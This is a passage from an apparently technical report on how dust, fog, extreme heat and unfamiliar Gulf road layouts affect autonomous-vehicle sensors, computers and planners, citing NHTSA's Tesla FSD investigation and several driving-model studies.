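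| Share of peak intensity that survived | Object is the strongest peak | Object is among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | not stated here | 87.1% |
| 40% to 70% | 26.4% | 65.8% |
| Less than 40% | 11.6% | 34.9% |

In the thickest fog, a lidar that kept only the strongest peak would have lost the object on almost nine rays in ten. Keeping three peaks tripled the number of rays that captured the object, but it was still lost on about two-thirds of them. By the two-way formula, when visibility is 200 metres, less than 40 per cent of the signal survives from anything more than 23 metres away, so a pedestrian at 50 metres would fall in the hardest group.

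Full-waveform processing keeps the whole returning signal instead of a few peaks, so software could search it for a weak peak that an ordinary lidar would discard. Ikeda and colleagues recorded the signal in 700 one-nanosecond steps, each equivalent to about 15 centimetres of distance. Each frame has 400 by 512 pixels and therefore produces about 143 million values, which is a lot of data. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published results for any method of recovering the hidden objects, so the benefit is unproven.

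Fog experiments are useful for dust because fog and dust both weaken the lidar pulse and scatter some of it back. They can show that the return signal often still contains an object's peak, though other peaks are stronger, and that a lidar that records more echoes captures more of these object peaks. The percentages measured in fog don't apply to dust, because fog consists of round water droplets, while dust grains are irregular, vary in size and mineral content, and may absorb more of the laser light. At the same visibility, fog and dust can therefore return different amounts of light to the sensor (backscatter). Fog experiments also don't reproduce the orange tint that dust gives camera images or the dry layer it leaves on the car.

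### Radar

Car radar usually works at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Most grains in a dust storm are less than a tenth of a millimetre across, and particles so much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the radar signal. Radar can therefore measure the distance and speed of a car that neither the cameras nor the lidar can detect.

Radar's long wavelength also limits its detail. A radar's angular resolution is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With an antenna 10 centimetres wide (an illustrative figure), the resolution is a little over 2 degrees, or about 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used had pixels a tenth of a degree wide, which cover about 9 centimetres at that distance. A radar may therefore merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside him, although it can sometimes separate them by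 speed if he is moving. It can't detect painted lane lines or the colour of a traffic light.

### Dirt, scratches and cleaning

Dust that settles on a sensor stays there after the storm passes. On a camera, it blurs part of the image, and when the sun is low it spreads glare over much of the rest. On a lidar window, it blocks some pulses and reflects others straight back into the receiver. Airport visibility readings don't measure this buildup, so the vehicle has to monitor its own sensor windows.

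Blown sand can also scratch the sensor windows, which washing cannot repair. Low sensors are probably more exposed than those on the roof because coarser grains move mostly near the ground. Wipers can add to the damage by dragging grit across the surface. Compressed air can remove loose dust first, leaving liquid and wipers for what sticks. On the humid Gulf coast, dew can turn dust into a film that air alone may not remove. Each spray also uses some of a limited supply of fluid, so a test of a cleaning system should last as long as a dusty working day.

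### The Tesla investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in which poor visibility may have impaired the cameras of Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). It opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD, which requires driver supervision, is also on trial in Abu Dhabi.

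NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, by which time it had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

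Tesla began developing an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Based on its analysis, Tesla said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. NHTSA believes the true number of crashes may be higher because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer the 24 groups of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many of its training and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked why Tesla changed the degraded-vision alert from red to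 yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. When it sent the letter, NHTSA was still investigating an alleged defect and had not ordered a recall.

Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's summary doesn't break down the nine crashes by glare, fog and dust, and it isn't possible to calculate a crash rate without the distance driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could help with that calculation.

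The investigation concerns a Level 2 system, so it examines whether the system warned the driver in time. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so if its software doesn't detect that the cameras can't see far enough, the car will slow down only if another sensor picks up the danger.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued then that cameras were far more precise, and that a car with both had to choose between them when their readings conflicted. Such conflicts are a real problem because radar can misidentify a reflection from a metal barrier as a car, and a system that relies on that reading will brake unnecessarily. Cameras also provide the colour and detail needed to read signs and traffic lights. People manage to drive by sight alone, but they also crash in dust storms.

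Tesla also says that better use of camera data can overcome some poor conditions. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated degradation from glare. Reading the sensor's data more directly could also help preserve faint contrasts in dust, but it can't recover light that dust has scattered away. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the method in reduced visibility.

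Some claims on both sides go further than the evidence. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify the statement. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes the camera-only system as essentially blind in glare, fog or dust. That is too sweeping for moderate dust, because when visibility is 200 metres, an object 50 metres from the camera keeps 38 per cent of its clear-air contrast.

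NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. The document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* cautions that the title might be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical situation. The title alone doesn't prove that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake.

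Combining sensors reduces missed detections only if the sensors fail at different times. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians (illustrative numbers). If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 1 per cent of the time. But if one pedestrian in ten appears in thick dust, and both systems miss everyone in thick dust and nobody elsewhere, they miss the same 10 per cent. Adding lidar then doesn't help in dust, even if it helps at night.

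Radar is the most useful addition here because dust hardly affects it. If it detected half of the pedestrians that the camera and lidar both missed, the combined system would miss 5 per cent instead of 10. To get this benefit in thick dust, the software has to brake on radar detections alone, without waiting for a camera or lidar to confirm them, but the car may then brake for more of the radar's false detections.

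## What extreme heat does to sensors and computers

Heat can affect cameras, lidar, radar and the computer that processes their data, all at the same time. Dust hardly affects radar, so a car in a dust storm still has one kind of sensor that works. If heat slows the computer down, the car reacts late even to things its sensors detected clearly.

### How hot the electronics get

The air around a car in the Gulf can approach 50°C. Khaleej Times' *UAE temperatures near 50°C* (2026) reports 49.8°C in Al Dhafra, a region of Abu Dhabi, on 24 June 2026. Midday sunlight delivers roughly 1,000 more watts per square metre. Asphalt in full sun is often 20 degrees hotter than the air, and it warms low-mounted sensors from below. The driving computer also turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat.

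Engineers estimate how hot a chip will get with a simple formula:

chip temperature = surrounding temperature + power × thermal resistance

*Calibration and Stability Analysis of the VLP-16 Laser Scanner* (Glennie, Kusari and Facchin, 2016) reports that the lidar draws 8 watts and that its inside settled at about 50°C in a room at about 20°C. It therefore warmed by about 30 degrees, or 3.75 degrees for each watt it gave off, a ratio called thermal resistance. In 50°C air, the inside would settle at about 80°C. The lidar is 10.3 centimetres across, so the midday sun would also put about 8 watts on its top, as much heat as it produces itself, though the casing would pass some of that straight back to the air.

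A computer in a closed compartment heats the air around it, and its main chip runs hotter than that air. The table is based on illustrative numbers. The computer gives off 300 watts, including 100 from the main chip. The thermal resistance is 0.05 degrees per watt between the compartment and the outside, and 0.3 between the chip and the compartment. In the last column, dust in the fins of the heat sink has raised the 0.3 to 0.4.

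| | 25°C day | 50°C day | 50°C day, dusty heat sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air | 25°C | 50°C | 50°C |
| Compartment air | 40°C | 65°C | 65°C |
| Main chip | 70°C | 95°C | 105°C |

Each extra degree outside makes the chip a degree hotter, so a computer with ample thermal margin in a mild city may have almost none in Dubai. The table doesn't account for sunlight, which can heat the inside of a parked car in the UAE to 60°C or more in summer, according to road-safety experts quoted in Khaleej Times' *Car parked under sun can hit 60ºC* (2026). If the compartment in the example started at 60°C and the computer ran at full power, the chip would heat up toward 105°C, even with a clean heat sink, until the air conditioning cooled the compartment.

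### Throttling and delay

Most processors are built to throttle above a set temperature, which means they lower their clock speed, and usually their voltage, to produce less heat. *DaDe* (2022), a paper on an object detector that adjusts to processing delays, reports that the hardware used in that research slowed to 70 per cent of its normal processing speed at 90°C and lost up to half its performance at 100°C. A robotaxi's computer may throttle at different temperatures, which operators in the Gulf have not disclosed.

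If the chip in the table behaved like this one, it would throttle on a 50°C day. Cutting its power from 100 watts to about 86 would bring it back to 90°C, but the work would take longer. If the software normally needs, say, 100 milliseconds to process a camera frame, it needs 143 when the chip runs at 70 per cent of normal speed and 200 at half speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, before any braking begins.

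The delay can also build up. If the camera delivers ten frames a second and the computer can finish only seven, the software must skip three frames every second or fall further and further behind. A computer with spare capacity avoids this. Software that needs 60 milliseconds per frame at full speed needs 86 when the computer is throttled to 70 per cent, which is still less than the 100 milliseconds between frames. Developers can therefore design for throttling, but a heat test has to load the computer as heavily as a crowded junction would, because driving a hot car round an empty track may never reveal the problem.

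A sensor that overheats may shut down. If it takes one second to restart, a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres without that sensor's data. Other sensors can fill the gap unless the heat has shut them down too.

These distances are calculated from component data. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a robotaxi reacting later because its computer was hot.

### Lidar in heat and sunlight

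At least one study has tested a hot lidar on a complete car. Park, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, put a car in a heated chamber with a square target in front of it. They raised the temperature in steps of 5 degrees, within limits they had recorded in the Nevada desert in summer. The lidar returned about as many points from the target when hot as it had at the start. Park and colleagues write that the intensity of those points also stayed almost the same, but their summary of results gives an increase of 19.8 per cent. They found no loss of signal and suggest that the lidar may correct for its own temperature.

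Bright light had a larger effect. When Park and colleagues shone artificial sunlight at the lidar, at the highest brightness they had measured in Nevada, the average intensity of returns from a target fell by 47 per cent. The number of points fell by less than 2 per cent, but the target was close, and they warn that the maximum detection range could shrink because sunlight adds noise that makes returns harder to detect. On a real road, the same lidar got fewer points from a white car 10 to 50 metres ahead by day than by night. A hot-weather test after sunset, or in a chamber without lamps, would miss this effect.

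Heat could shift a lidar's distance measurements, and the chamber test doesn't settle whether it does. One nanosecond of extra delay in the electronics would add 15 centimetres. Glennie and colleagues tested for this by leaving three lidars in a freezer overnight and letting them warm up in front of a flat wall. As the inside warmed from 0°C to 40°C, no laser's average error changed by more than 15 millimetres, which is negligible for driving. But the test ended at 40°C, below the roughly 50°C at which the same lidars run in an ordinary room, so it doesn't show what happens at the 80°C that the formula gives for a Gulf afternoon.

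*Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) describes another model that did drift. The lidar started at 27°C, 1.45 metres from a white wall, and its measured distance to the wall changed as it warmed up. The suggested cause is a mirror bent by the heat. Both tests are about a decade old and each used a single sensor on a bench, so a developer would have to repeat them on the lidar its cars carry.

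### Cameras, radar and alignment

An image sensor produces a small current even in darkness, which adds noise to the picture. By a common rule of thumb, this current doubles with about every 8°C of warming, so a sensor at 85°C produces about 32 times as much as one at 45°C. In daylight, the signal from the scene is much larger than the noise. At night, the camera has to collect light for longer and amplify the signal more, so the noise could hide a pedestrian in dark clothes. The worst time for a camera may therefore be a hot evening, soon after the car has stood in the sun.

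Heat also distorts lenses and their mounts. Kettelgerdes, Böhm and Elger (2022), in *Correlating Intrinsic Parameters and Sharpness for Condition Monitoring of Automotive Imaging Sensors*, tested a depth-sensing camera at various operating temperatures. Heat deformed its optics and made the image less sharp. Recalibrating the camera revealed part of this loss, so a car might monitor its lenses this way while in service. The study again tested only a single component.

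The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives maximum operating temperatures of 125°C for radar, 60°C for lidar and 40°C for cameras. Dubai is hotter than the camera limit on an average July afternoon. However, the survey takes each sensor's range from a single reference, and many cameras made for cars tolerate much higher temperatures, so the data sheet for the specific camera is a better guide.

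A radar can lose accuracy even within its temperature limits. It works out an object's direction from tiny differences in when waves reach its antennas, and warming can change the delay in one antenna's channel more than in another's. If two antennas are half a wavelength apart and heat shifts one signal by 5 degrees of a wave's 360-degree cycle (illustrative figures), an object straight ahead would appear about 1.6 degrees to one side. At a distance of 50 metres, that is an error of 1.4 metres, which could make the radar place a car in the wrong lane. Real radars combine many antennas, which should reduce the error.

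*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of heat-related calibration drift in lidar and radar, and of radar packaging that deforms. The researchers find that work on radar faults is scarce compared with work on cameras and lidar, and that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and include few faults inside the sensors. A developer is therefore unlikely to find recordings of an overheated radar to train or test with.

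The structure that holds the sensors also expands in the heat. As another illustrative example, suppose an aluminium bracket has two legs that are 10 centimetres tall and 10 centimetres apart. If the sunny leg is 20 degrees hotter, it becomes about 0.05 millimetres longer than the other. This tilts the sensor and shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about 5 centimetres. That shift is small compared with a pedestrian, and only a much larger distortion would cause lidar points to be matched with the wrong object in the camera image.

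Software can check for such distortions. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) presents a method for detecting, while the car drives, that its camera and lidar are no longer aligned, and lists temperature changes as one possible cause. The method missed some of the errors that the test introduced in the camera's own settings, such as its focal length. That is a weakness in the Gulf, because heat can change the lens as well as the camera's angle.

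### Mirage and shimmer

Hot asphalt warms the air just above it, and light bends as it passes between this air and the cooler air higher up. At a shallow enough viewing angle, the road appears to reflect the sky, as if it were wet. For example, if the air is 70°C at the surface and 50°C at the camera's height, this mirage would appear at angles below about 0.3 degrees. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, it would begin roughly 280 metres ahead.

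That is much farther than a taxi needs to see pedestrians on a city street. It matters more on a fast desert highway, where a mirage can hide distant lane markings or make a car look joined to its reflection. Shimmer, the wobbling of an image seen through rising hot air, also gets worse with distance. A developer can infer these effects from optics, but needs recordings from a hot road to find out whether they confuse a detector.

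### Component grades and accelerated ageing

Chips for cars come in temperature grades. Under AEC-Q100, a qualification standard of the Automotive Electronics Council, grade 3 chips must work in surroundings from −40°C to 85°C. The upper limit is 105°C for grade 2, 125°C for grade 1 and 150°C for grade 0. The 65°C compartment in the earlier example is within the limit for all four grades. But a chip's grade doesn't indicate whether the compartment will stay at 65°C or how fast the software will run there.

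Heat also wears electronics out over years, and manufacturers can't wait years for a result. They run parts hotter than in normal use and calculate how much faster the parts age, using the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly temperature speeds up a particular kind of damage. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a part that runs at 55°C in use and 105°C in the test ages about 26 times faster in the test. A thousand hours of testing therefore represent about 26,000 hours of use, or about three years of continuous operation.

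The result depends heavily on the assumed operating temperature. If the part runs at 65°C in use, the factor drops to about 13. The main chip in the example runs at 95°C on a hot day, and the 105°C test would age it less than twice as fast as use at that temperature. The assumed activation energy matters just as much. For a part that runs at 55°C, the factor is about 10 at 0.5 eV and 67 at 0.9 eV. Different kinds of damage have different activation energies, so one test cannot speed them all up equally.

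A constant-temperature test also misses damage from repeated heating and cooling. A chip, its solder and the circuit board expand by different amounts, so each cycle strains the joints, which can eventually crack. A robotaxi that heats up while parked and cools down while driving may go through several cycles a day. Kettelgerdes (2023) describes a more realistic test, in which a bench repeatedly cycles three car lidars between −10°C and 85°C while recording their laser power, dead pixels and calibration.

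Neither kind of test normally includes dust in the cooling system. In the earlier table, the dusty heat sink made the chip 10 degrees hotter. By the Arrhenius formula with 0.7 eV, this alone would make the chip age nearly twice as fast. The tests also normally leave out humidity. Padilla, writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, lists moisture and prolonged overheating among the most common causes of damage to sensor modules. Texas Instruments sells temperature sensors, so it has an interest in the subject, but the warning about moisture applies to any fleet on the Gulf coast.

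### Heat tests on whole vehicles

The best-documented test for the Gulf checked passenger comfort. AviationPros' *2getthere’s New Group Rapid Transit (GRT) Vehicle Passes Extreme Test* describes how the Dutch company 2getthere put a prototype of its 24-passenger driverless shuttle for Dubai's Bluewaters Island in a climate chamber. The harshest test combined 52°C air, 3 per cent humidity and 1,040 watts of simulated sunlight per square metre. This was deliberately severe, because in Dubai sunlight peaks around noon and the temperature peaks in mid-afternoon. A 3,000-watt heater simulated the passengers' body heat, and the air conditioning kept the cabin at 23°C. The testers also checked how quickly the cabin recovered after the doors had been open for up to six minutes.

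These conditions are unusually precise, and another developer could reproduce them. But the published results cover only the cabin and give no temperatures for the shuttle's sensors or computer. If a vehicle's air conditioning also cools its electronics, a full cabin could make them hotter.

In 2017, after almost a year of work in a climate-controlled wind tunnel, Waymo tested its driving hardware in the heat on a steep desert road near Davis Dam, in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip and in Death Valley. According to Waymo's *Beating the Heat*, its Chrysler Pacifica minivans drove in stop-and-go traffic and idled for long periods while instruments took more than 200 measurements a second. Idling is a good test because no wind cools the car. Waymo concluded that the hardware was ready for extreme heat, but it gave no test temperatures or pass criteria. The vans' sensors and computers are also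 several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Even less detail has been published about recent tests in the Gulf. Tesla ran heat and durability tests at 50°C in the Dubai desert in 2022, but had not announced the results when The National (2022) reported on the tests. In September 2026, Dubai opened a test centre where WeRide, Pony.ai and Tesla have already held trials. The National's *Dubai unveils advanced testing facility to prepare autonomous vehicles for the roads* (2026) reports that the centre's 248 test scenarios include difficult weather, but gives no temperature that a vehicle must withstand.

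No robotaxi operator in the Gulf appears to have published heat test results for its sensors and computers. WeRide (2026) says that it has run public robotaxis in Abu Dhabi since 2021. Its driverless cars there worked through the summer of 2026, but the company has not published how often a computer throttled, a sensor restarted or a car stayed off the road in the hottest hours.

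## Roads and road users the system has not met before

A car with clean sensors and a cool computer can still make mistakes on a road unlike those in its training data. Several American developers started in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cities consist largely of street grids with traffic lights and all-way stops. Big multi-lane roundabouts are rare there but common in the Gulf.

### How Gulf roads differ

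Abu Dhabi has more than 460 roundabouts, according to *Evaluating safety effectiveness of roundabouts in Abu Dhabi* (Dabbour, Al Awadhi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers measured speeds at 18 of them and found that drivers typically went faster than design guides recommend. Only 4.1 per cent of the drivers they surveyed showed a comprehensive understanding of the rules. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that everyone at a roundabout there knows who goes first. The study didn't include Californian drivers, so it doesn't show that drivers in Abu Dhabi are worse. Crashes at intersections of all kinds account for one-third of road deaths in Abu Dhabi City, according to *Adoption of Mixed Logit Models and Observational Before-After Studies*.

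Many main roads in Gulf cities have a raised median, so drivers often have to pass a destination on the other side and come back through a U-turn opening. If the turn takes 6 seconds and oncoming traffic is moving at 80 km/h (illustrative figures), the car needs a gap of at least 133 metres. When dust cuts visibility to 200 metres, a vehicle 133 metres away keeps about 7 per cent of its clear-air contrast on camera and returns less than 1 per cent of its clear-air lidar signal. The car may therefore be unable to make a routine U-turn safely in dust.

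Service roads often run a few metres from the main road and have a much lower speed limit. A car whose system locates it on the wrong road will drive at the wrong speed. The limit is 140 km/h on Abu Dhabi's fastest highways and 65 mph, or about 105 km/h, on most Bay Area freeways. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 151 metres to stop from 140 km/h and 85 metres from 105 km/h.

Speed humps are easy to miss at a distance. Suppose a lidar is mounted 2 metres above the road and its rows of pixels are a tenth of a degree apart. At 50 metres, those rows would fall about 2 metres apart on the road surface, so only one or two would hit a hump 4 metres long and 8 centimetres high. If sand has also covered the hump's paint, the camera may not help much.

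Signs are usually in Arabic and English, so software that reads the text must handle both scripts. Where a sign uses Eastern Arabic numerals, the digit for five looks much like a Western zero.

### One roundabout, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a three-lane roundabout from the south and needs to leave to the west. Traffic circulates anticlockwise, so the car passes the eastern and northern exits first. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

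At a Bay Area crossing, a car turning left takes the left lane and steers left. At a Gulf roundabout, the left lane is also correct for a left turn, but the car has to steer right to go around the island. A network that had learned only the first pattern might steer into the circulating traffic. Leaving the roundabout is a subtler problem because lane layouts vary. At some roundabouts, the lane markings spiral outwards and lead the car to its exit. At others, the lanes form complete rings, and a car on the inside has to cross the outer lanes to leave.

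Right-of-way rules also differ. The first driver to arrive at an all-way stop goes first, but at the roundabout the robotaxi must give way to traffic already circulating, however long the robotaxi has been waiting. A system that applied the all-way-stop rule there would pull out in front of someone who had priority.

The robotaxi then has to predict whether a car coming from its left will leave before reaching it. Suppose half of these cars leave, and that where the system was trained, 90 per cent of the drivers who leave indicate right, as do 5 per cent of those who carry on. A car that is indicating right then has a 95 per cent chance of leaving and a 5 per cent chance of continuing across the robotaxi's path. If the figures in the new city are 60 and 20 per cent, the chance that it continues rises to 25 per cent. As with headlight flashes, the developer needs to know what local drivers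 did after indicating, which more images of roundabouts won't show. Dabbour and colleagues studied speeds and knowledge of the rules, not indicators, and the robotaxi operators haven't published any rates of indicator use.

Finally, the robotaxi has to choose a gap. If it needs 4 seconds to enter and the next car is 40 metres away, it can go if that car is travelling at 30 km/h, because the car will take 4.8 seconds to arrive. At 50 km/h, the car will arrive in 2.9 seconds. Radar and lidar can measure the car's speed, so a robotaxi that simply divides distance by speed will wait. But it could enter when it should wait if its software predicts that the other car will slow down, as cars did at the roundabouts in its training data. This is a realistic concern at the speeds driven in Abu Dhabi.

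With three lanes, the robotaxi needs a gap in every lane it will cross, and a lorry in the outer lane can hide a car in the middle one. A system can also fail by being too cautious. If it requires a gap so large that one rarely occurs in heavy traffic, it will wait at the entry while the queue grows behind it.

Xia's Apollo Go car passed smoothly through several roundabouts in Dubai, but Baidu hasn't published how often its cars hesitate or brake hard at them.

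### What a detailed map can and cannot do

A detailed map helps most with the first two steps. It stores which approach lane leads to which exit, whether the lanes spiral, and where the car must give way. It can also record humps, U-turn openings and the speed limit on each side of a service-road divider. If sand hides the lane markings, the car can still locate the lanes by matching kerbs, lamp posts and buildings to the map.

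The map doesn't help the car predict what other drivers will do, and sand on the road makes them harder to predict. Drivers who can't see the markings may form two lines of traffic where the map has three lanes. A car that keeps to its mapped lane could then end up between the two lines. Sand can also block a lane that the map still shows as open.

A road can also change after it has been mapped. Ashghal, Qatar's public works authority, converted two roundabouts on Al Sailiya Road into junctions with traffic lights and built service roads there. In 2020, its *Completion of Infrastructure Services for 7,833 Plots of Citizens’ Subdivisions* listed a film about the conversion. A map made before the work would show the wrong lanes and priority rules.

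Roadworks change layouts faster, sometimes overnight. In Abu Dhabi, contractors need permits for works that affect traffic, and officials inspect the detours under Abu Dhabi Mobility's *Procedures Manual for the Implementation of the Executive Policy of Traffic Detours*. An operator with access to the permits could mark a closure on its map before the cones go up, but its cars would still need to detect cones that a contractor had put somewhere else. None of the operators has published how quickly it updates its maps.

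Some developers try to avoid this problem with map-light systems, which identify lanes from sensor data during the drive and use little more than an ordinary navigation map for the route. These systems have no detailed map to go out of date, but they depend more on visible markings, and their sensors can't detect exits hidden behind the central island.

A system without a stored map may still have memorised the roads it was trained on. *Don't Test Where You Trained* examines a standard driving benchmark in which 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers divided the data again so that training and test areas did not overlap. They then compared models trained on the old and new divisions, using scenes absent from both training sets. The three models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new division. One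 of them, DiffusionDrive, lost 6.9 points at places the original training drives had passed through, but only 0.7 elsewhere. When trained on the original division, it drew roads that no camera could see, and it did this much worse without training drives from those places. The effect persisted when the researchers stopped training the models to draw maps.

The evidence on how much memory matters is mixed. In an earlier experiment using partly re-rendered scenes, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for another of the three models. When *Don't Test Where You Trained* repeated the test on the original recordings, DiffusionDrive and one other model lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The experiments used different models as well as different scenes, so they don't settle how much memory affects driving in general. For the Gulf, it matters that memorisation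 can happen at all, because engineers can correct a stored map when a roundabout becomes a junction, but they can't easily find and correct the same roundabout in a network's weights.

### Roadworks, blocked roads and camels

*Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of roadworks into simulations. Removing the moving vehicles made little difference to the scores of the planners tested in them, so the altered layout was the main difficulty. One planner, Pluto, takes the centre lines of the mapped lanes as input, which the researchers suggest helps it in normal driving but makes it less able to leave its lane when roadworks require it.

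Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured the effect of altered layouts more directly by building 100 pairs of short routes in a simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes.

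One model, TransFuser++, scored 33 out of 100 at roadworks and zero when the main warning sign was missing. Another, PlanT 2.0, received the exact position of every object, but its score still fell from 100 to zero when the cones were missing. The models often failed to stop when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, apparently because they had learned to react to cones and signs instead of checking whether the road was clear. Sand that drifts across a lane usually has no cones or signs to mark it.

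The animal tests are the closest evidence on camels. Two of the models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, which they sometimes mistook for pedestrians. They often ignored or misclassified compact animals such as pigs. A camel's long legs might make it easier to recognise, at least while it is standing. But the tests used simulated animals on short routes, and a camel on a desert highway at night is a much harder case. Hitting a camel is unusually dangerous because the car knocks its legs away and its heavy body can land on the windscreen. No operator in the Gulf appears to have published tests with camels.

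### Planners in unseen cities

Several experiments have tested a planner in a city absent from its training data. The easiest to run are open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with the one a human driver took, without carrying out the plan. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports such a test of a planner trained only in Boston. The planner's average error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. Letting the system adjust itself during the test lowered the collision rate in all three districts, but in the worst one only from 0.51 to 0.47 per cent. *RoCA* (2025) reports that adding a module during training makes a planner more robust in a new city without any local adaptation.

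Closed-loop tests carry out the plan in simulation, so small errors can build up. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners developed on data from the United States and Singapore in 1,182 scenarios from San Francisco and four German cities. The table gives their scores out of 100 when traffic was replayed from the recordings.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | All new cities | San Francisco | Munich |
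|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 86.5 | 57.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 77.8 | 57.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of human drivers | 89.9 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 21.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 59.5 | 45.6 |
| PlanTF | Imitation of human drivers | 84.3 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| Recorded human driver | None | 96.4 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 90.0 |

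Four of the five planners scored within about 4 points of each other in familiar cities, but those scores were a poor guide to performance elsewhere. PDM-Closed and CaRL each avoided causing a collision in 89 per cent of the new scenarios. However, PDM-Closed covered only half as much of the route as the human driver, while CaRL covered 83 per cent as much. Hesitation like PDM-Closed's would be a problem at a busy roundabout.

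CaRL's training rewarded much the same things as the score does, which may inflate its result. PLUTO's score depended on whether the surrounding traffic could react to it, rising from 36.7 to 63.0 when it could. The new scenarios also contained far more pedestrians and cyclists than the training data, and Canevaro and colleagues didn't separate the effect of this from the effects of road layout or local driving habits. The scores therefore can't predict performance on a fast Gulf road with few pedestrians.

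*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* shows that a map alone can help a driving policy adapt to a new city. A policy trained to imitate drivers in Boston reached its goal in 42 per cent of Singapore scenarios and left the road in 36 per cent. The researchers then loaded Singapore's map into a simulator and had copies of the policy practise there against each other, without any recordings of local drivers. The success rate rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on the version, and in a breakdown of the failures the share that involved leaving the road fell to 0.9 per cent. Practising on Boston's map instead helped much less.

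A developer could do this for Dubai before its first car arrived. But in the main evaluation, the policy controlled every moving vehicle, so it never encountered a local driver whose habits differed from its own. The researchers name local driving culture as a remaining challenge. The method is promising for lane choice at a roundabout, but the car doesn't learn from it how local drivers use their indicators.

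A small amount of local data can help too, although the evidence is less clear than it first looks. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with a specialised module for each of four areas, three in Japan and one a controlled test site, and tested it on three new maps in Japan. Choosing the best module for every scene reduced the average sideways offset by only 0.9 metres. Retraining with 20 scenes from one of the new maps, mixed with older scenes, reduced it from 12.4 to 6.9 metres across all three maps.

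However, this offset measures how far the planned path moves sideways from the direction of the starting lane, not from the correct route. Two other methods had low offsets partly because they planned hardly any movement. In a separate test on American and Singaporean data, retraining improved the offsets but made closed-loop driving worse. Twenty local scenes may be a good start for the Gulf, but a developer would have to check the result in closed loop.

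### What developers claim

The British developer Wayve published a report in 2025 on driving in 500 cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* interprets it as evidence that a large model can transfer without local training to cities similar to those in its data, but that cities with distinctly different traffic still require local recordings. Applied Intuition, the company behind *TerraZero*, claims that its policies drive in new cities without any human examples. That result comes from a simulator that supplies the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, so it doesn't test whether the car could detect lanes under sand or vehicles in dust.

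Autogo runs robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with technology developed in China. According to company statements in The National, its cars had to "learn" to deal with roundabouts and speed bumps, and drove along sandy streets and paths to collect data. The company says it tested them for tens of thousands of kilometres, and that staff in a command centre can override a car's decisions. The cars still carried a safety officer when commercial service began on Yas Island in March 2026.

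These statements support the idea that experience in China didn't cover everything. They omit how the cars performed at roundabouts before and after the training, and whether engineers changed the networks, the maps or the rules.

### False satellite positions

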